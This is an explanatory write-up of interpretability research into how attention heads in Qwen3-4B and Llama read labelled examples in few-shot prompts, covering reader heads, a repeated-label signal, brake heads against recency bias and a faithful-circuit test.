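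The sink that Gao and Gao studied can also affect the answer. It is at position 0, where these heads look when they aren't reading labels. Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B have no start marker, so that position contains the first word of the prompt. When the researchers replaced the value there in Qwen with the value from another prompt, the margin fell by 1.50 nats. Setting it to zero in the reader layers lowered the margin by about 0.3 nats on prompts where no label repeats, and by almost nothing when labels do repeat.

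### A signal that some label has repeated

In Qwen3-4B, whether the readers attend to the labels or the first token depends partly on whether any label occurs twice. The model gives the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six.

More examples could help for many reasons, so Gao and Gao compared four-example prompts that differ only in whether labels repeat. One version uses two labels twice each, and the other gives the same sentences four different labels. With four different labels, reader head 29.11 puts 0.91 of its attention on the first token.

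The researchers found a direction in the residual stream at the last arrow that perfectly separates new prompts whose labels repeat from those whose labels don't. Projections onto this direction average about +18 for the first kind and −21 for the second. Ablating the 16 duplicate-token heads reduced the +18 to about zero, while ablating 16 random heads changed it by at most 0.7. The duplicate-token heads therefore account for only about half of the difference between the two kinds of prompt, and the researchers don't know where the rest comes from. In a later experiment, the same ablation reduced the projection only from 18 to 13, and the researchers don't explain the discrepancy.

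To test whether the signal moves attention, Gao and Gao added it at the last arrow of prompts without repeated labels, in an amount that matched the natural difference between the two kinds of prompt. In three readers, the score of the first token fell by 1.75, 3.25 and 3.65 relative to the matching labels. This multiplied the ratio of attention on matching labels to attention on the first token by about 6, 26 and 38. A random direction of the same length changed the scores by at most 0.2. The signal also raised the scores of matching labels relative to other labels, but only by 0.34 to 0.48, so it mainly affects how much the readers attend to labels at all.

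The effect on the answer is less clear. The researchers ablated the duplicate-token heads and added the signal to prompts without repeated labels. Head 29.11's weight on the first token fell from 0.91 to 0.37, and the margin rose by 0.58 nats. When they removed the signal only from the queries of 20 readers, the weight rose back to 0.51 and the margin's increase fell to 0.43. So only about a quarter of the effect came through this proposed route, or about a third when they doubled the signal. Removing the signal from the MLPs' inputs had no specific effect, and the researchers can't say how the rest reaches the answer.

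In a separate experiment on Qwen3-4B with all its heads intact, adding the signal once raised the margin by only 0.25 nats, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The same step clearly raised the margin in Qwen models with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, by 0.95 to 1.75 nats. The control over reading is weaker in Llama, which still gives one of the labels on 67% of prompts without repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen3-4B. Ablating the duplicate-token heads in Llama and SmolLM3 changed the signal in the expected direction but didn't have the expected effect on the answers.

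Gao and Gao suggest that models learn this signal because most text isn't a list of labelled examples, and a label that never repeats is poor evidence that the labels follow a rule. To test this, they trained four-layer transformers on an artificial version of the task. The signal didn't develop when the labels in non-repeating prompts were reliable, but when those prompts had unpredictable answers, it developed in all four training runs that learned the task. Steering along it had a strong effect in three of the four. The proposed incentive can therefore produce the signal, but the experiment doesn't show that it did so in Qwen.

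### A formula for the readers' attention

The readers' attention comes from a softmax, so Gao and Gao tried to predict it from a few constants. Suppose the prompt has $N$ labels, and $n$ of them have the same class as the new sentence. Measure all scores relative to a non-matching label, whose score is then 0. Let $s$ be the score of a matching label and $s_0$ the score of the first token, and let $r$ be the sum of the exponentials for all other tokens. The share of attention on matching labels is

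$$m = \frac{n\,e^{s}}{n\,e^{s} + (N-n) + r + e^{s_0}}$$

This follows from the definition of the softmax. The empirical claim is that each head's $s$, $s_0$ and $r$ stay the same when the prompt changes. The formula contains $r$ and $e^{s_0}$ only as a sum, so the researchers could estimate only two constants per head.

For an invented head with $e^s = 5$ and $r + e^{s_0} = 20$, the formula gives:

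| Labels in the prompt | Matching labels | Predicted share on matching labels |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.34 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.54 |
| 18 | 9 | 0.61 |

Gao and Gao estimated the constants on prompts with 12 examples and two to six classes. The formula was within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. With the same constants, its median error in predicting attention on prompts with one example per class was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama. However, the test includes every head that puts at least 0.03 of its attention on labels. An error below 0.1 is easy to achieve for heads near that threshold, so heads that attend strongly to labels are a better test of the formula.

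The formula failed on prompts with 18 examples. Gao and Gao had decided in advance that the median error should be below 0.07, but it was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, and the formula predicted too much attention for more than 90% of heads. Head 29.11, for example, put 0.18 of its attention on the matching labels when there were six and 0.19 when there were nine. Adding matching labels seems to spread a nearly fixed amount of attention over more labels.

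The sharpest readers' weight on the first token also stayed nearly constant, at 0.34 to 0.36 in Qwen. Adding matching labels would have reduced this weight if the scores had stayed the same, so the scores must change as the prompt gets longer. The researchers don't know why the scores change in a way that keeps both shares almost fixed.

### Why one reader matters so little

With two classes, the sharpest reader heads put 60 to 80% of their attention on the matching labels. Ablating any single reader head in Qwen had an effect of at most 0.09 nats, which changes the odds by less than a tenth, even though any of the sharpest heads would look like the source of the answer in a plot of the attention patterns.

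The explanation is in what the heads write. Leaving out the learned scaling in the final normalisation, the direct contribution of a head with share $m$ on the matching labels can't exceed

$$\frac{m\, \lVert W_{OV}\,(x_{\text{bar}} - x_{\text{foo}}) \rVert\, \lVert u_{\text{bar}} - u_{\text{foo}} \rVert}{\sigma}$$

where $x$ is the residual stream at a label token, $u$ is an unembedding vector and $\sigma$ is the divisor from the final normalisation. Even with all its attention on the right labels, a head contributes little if its OV circuit turns the difference between them into a short vector.

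Gao and Gao measured the heads' direct contributions in Qwen and found that none added more than 0.2 nats. In GPT-2 small, name mover 9.9 alone contributes almost 3 nats to the choice between two names. With at most 0.2 nats from each head, a margin of 1.3 nats in Qwen needs at least seven heads. Reversing an answer by 1.3 nats needs at least four, because a head can go from adding 0.2 to subtracting 0.2. In practice, 14 heads produce half of such a reversal and 46 produce 80% of it.

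The readers matter much more as a group. The researchers selected 20 readers on one set of prompts and ablated them together on new prompts, which lowered the margin by 0.74 nats. Ablating 20 random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02 nats. Patching in the outputs of 20 readers from a prompt that called for the other answer produced 60% of the full change. About a quarter of the readers' contribution went through later attention heads, about 40% through later MLPs, and the rest straight to the logits. In Llama, patching 20 readers also had a large effect, but it didn't seem to depend on later layers.

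The limit on each head's output doesn't fully explain why there are so many readers, because strengthening a few doesn't fully make up for losing the rest. Doubling the output of three readers raised the margin by up to 0.40 nats. But ablating the other 17 lowered it by 0.89 nats on prompts with rare labels such as "zorp" and "quil", and quadrupling the output of the remaining three recovered only about half of this loss. At eight times the output, the model did worse. The other readers must carry information that these three lack, and Gao and Gao leave open why training spread the task so widely.

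Other few-shot tasks may rely on fewer heads. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) studied prompts that teach an abstract pattern, such as repeating the first item after the second. Patching the outputs of 16 of a model's 208 heads from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with none raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. The contrast with Qwen is smaller than the single-head ablations suggest, since patching 20 of Qwen's 1,152 heads also produces most of the shift in the answer.

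### Heads that work against the last label

The readers tend to favour recent labels, with scores 0.5 to 0.85 higher for the last label in the list than for the first, other things being equal. The brake heads counteract this by lowering the logit of the most recent label, much as the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small lowers the logit of a word that earlier heads promote.

Ablating the 24 brake heads in Qwen raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while ablating 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. Without the brake heads, the model was more confident on average but tended to predict whichever label came last, so a higher margin doesn't mean the model is doing the task better.

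Testing Llama's heads one at a time would have missed both groups. Of the 288 heads the researchers tested individually, 271 changed the margin by at most 0.03 nats, and none changed it by more than 0.12. But ablating the 24 highest-ranked brakes together raised the margin by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for random heads. Ablating the 20 highest-ranked readers lowered it by 0.56 nats, compared with 0.00 for random heads.

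The origin of the brakes is unknown. Gao and Gao expected fine-tuning Qwen on prompts with many examples to strengthen the brakes, because a preference for recent labels does more harm in long prompts, but their effect hardly changed.

### Keeping only the named heads

Finally, Gao and Gao tested whether the heads they had named were enough, using Wang and colleagues' idea of a faithful circuit. They kept the named heads and the late MLPs, and replaced every other head's output at the last arrow with its output on a similar prompt. Every head still ran normally at all other positions, where the model builds its table of labels and classes, so the test covers only how the model reads that table.

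The researchers used two kinds of invented label. In Qwen, the margins come to:

| Heads kept at the last arrow | Rare labels ("zorp", "quil") | Short labels ("foo", "bar") |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| The 79 named heads | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| About as many random heads | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| None | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| The extended set of 189 heads | 2.40 | 1.44 |

The 79 heads clearly do better than random ones. Gao and Gao say that these heads keep about 60% of the margin. Here they keep 59% for rare labels and 49% for short ones, or 77% and 60% when averages replace individual outputs.

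The set of 189 heads produces a margin more than twice as large as the full model's. Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit is complete in the layers where the lookup happens, and that the heads left out mostly also reduce the margin. But Wang and colleagues' test requires a circuit to perform about as well as the model, not better, so the 189 heads are less faithful than the 79 because their margin is further from the full model's. The larger set shows that the named heads are enough to choose the right label, but it leaves out many heads that affect how strongly the model prefers that label.

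As in earlier circuits, the result depends heavily on the replacement outputs. When Gao and Gao used averages over ordinary text, the set of 67 heads that preceded the 79 did no better than random heads or no heads at all. The first version of their later test sometimes took the replacement from the same sentences with a different pair of labels, which accidentally supplied the answer's class. Correcting this error changed the result for the 79 heads on short labels from 0.49 nats above the full model to 0.28 nats below it.

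The other 110 heads came from experiments in which the labels were meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food". Gao and Gao ran each prompt once with the correct labels and once with them swapped, to separate the part of the margin that depends on the examples from the part that depends on the words' meanings. In Qwen, the two parts are 2.87 and 2.52 nats, so they almost cancel when the labels are swapped. Copying a meaningful word involved many more heads than copying "foo". Some of these heads attend to the same label tokens in both cases but hardly affect the answer when the label is arbitrary. With the 110 extra heads included, the circuit keeps nearly all of the part that depends on the examples, while the preference for a word's usual meaning comes largely from outside the circuit.
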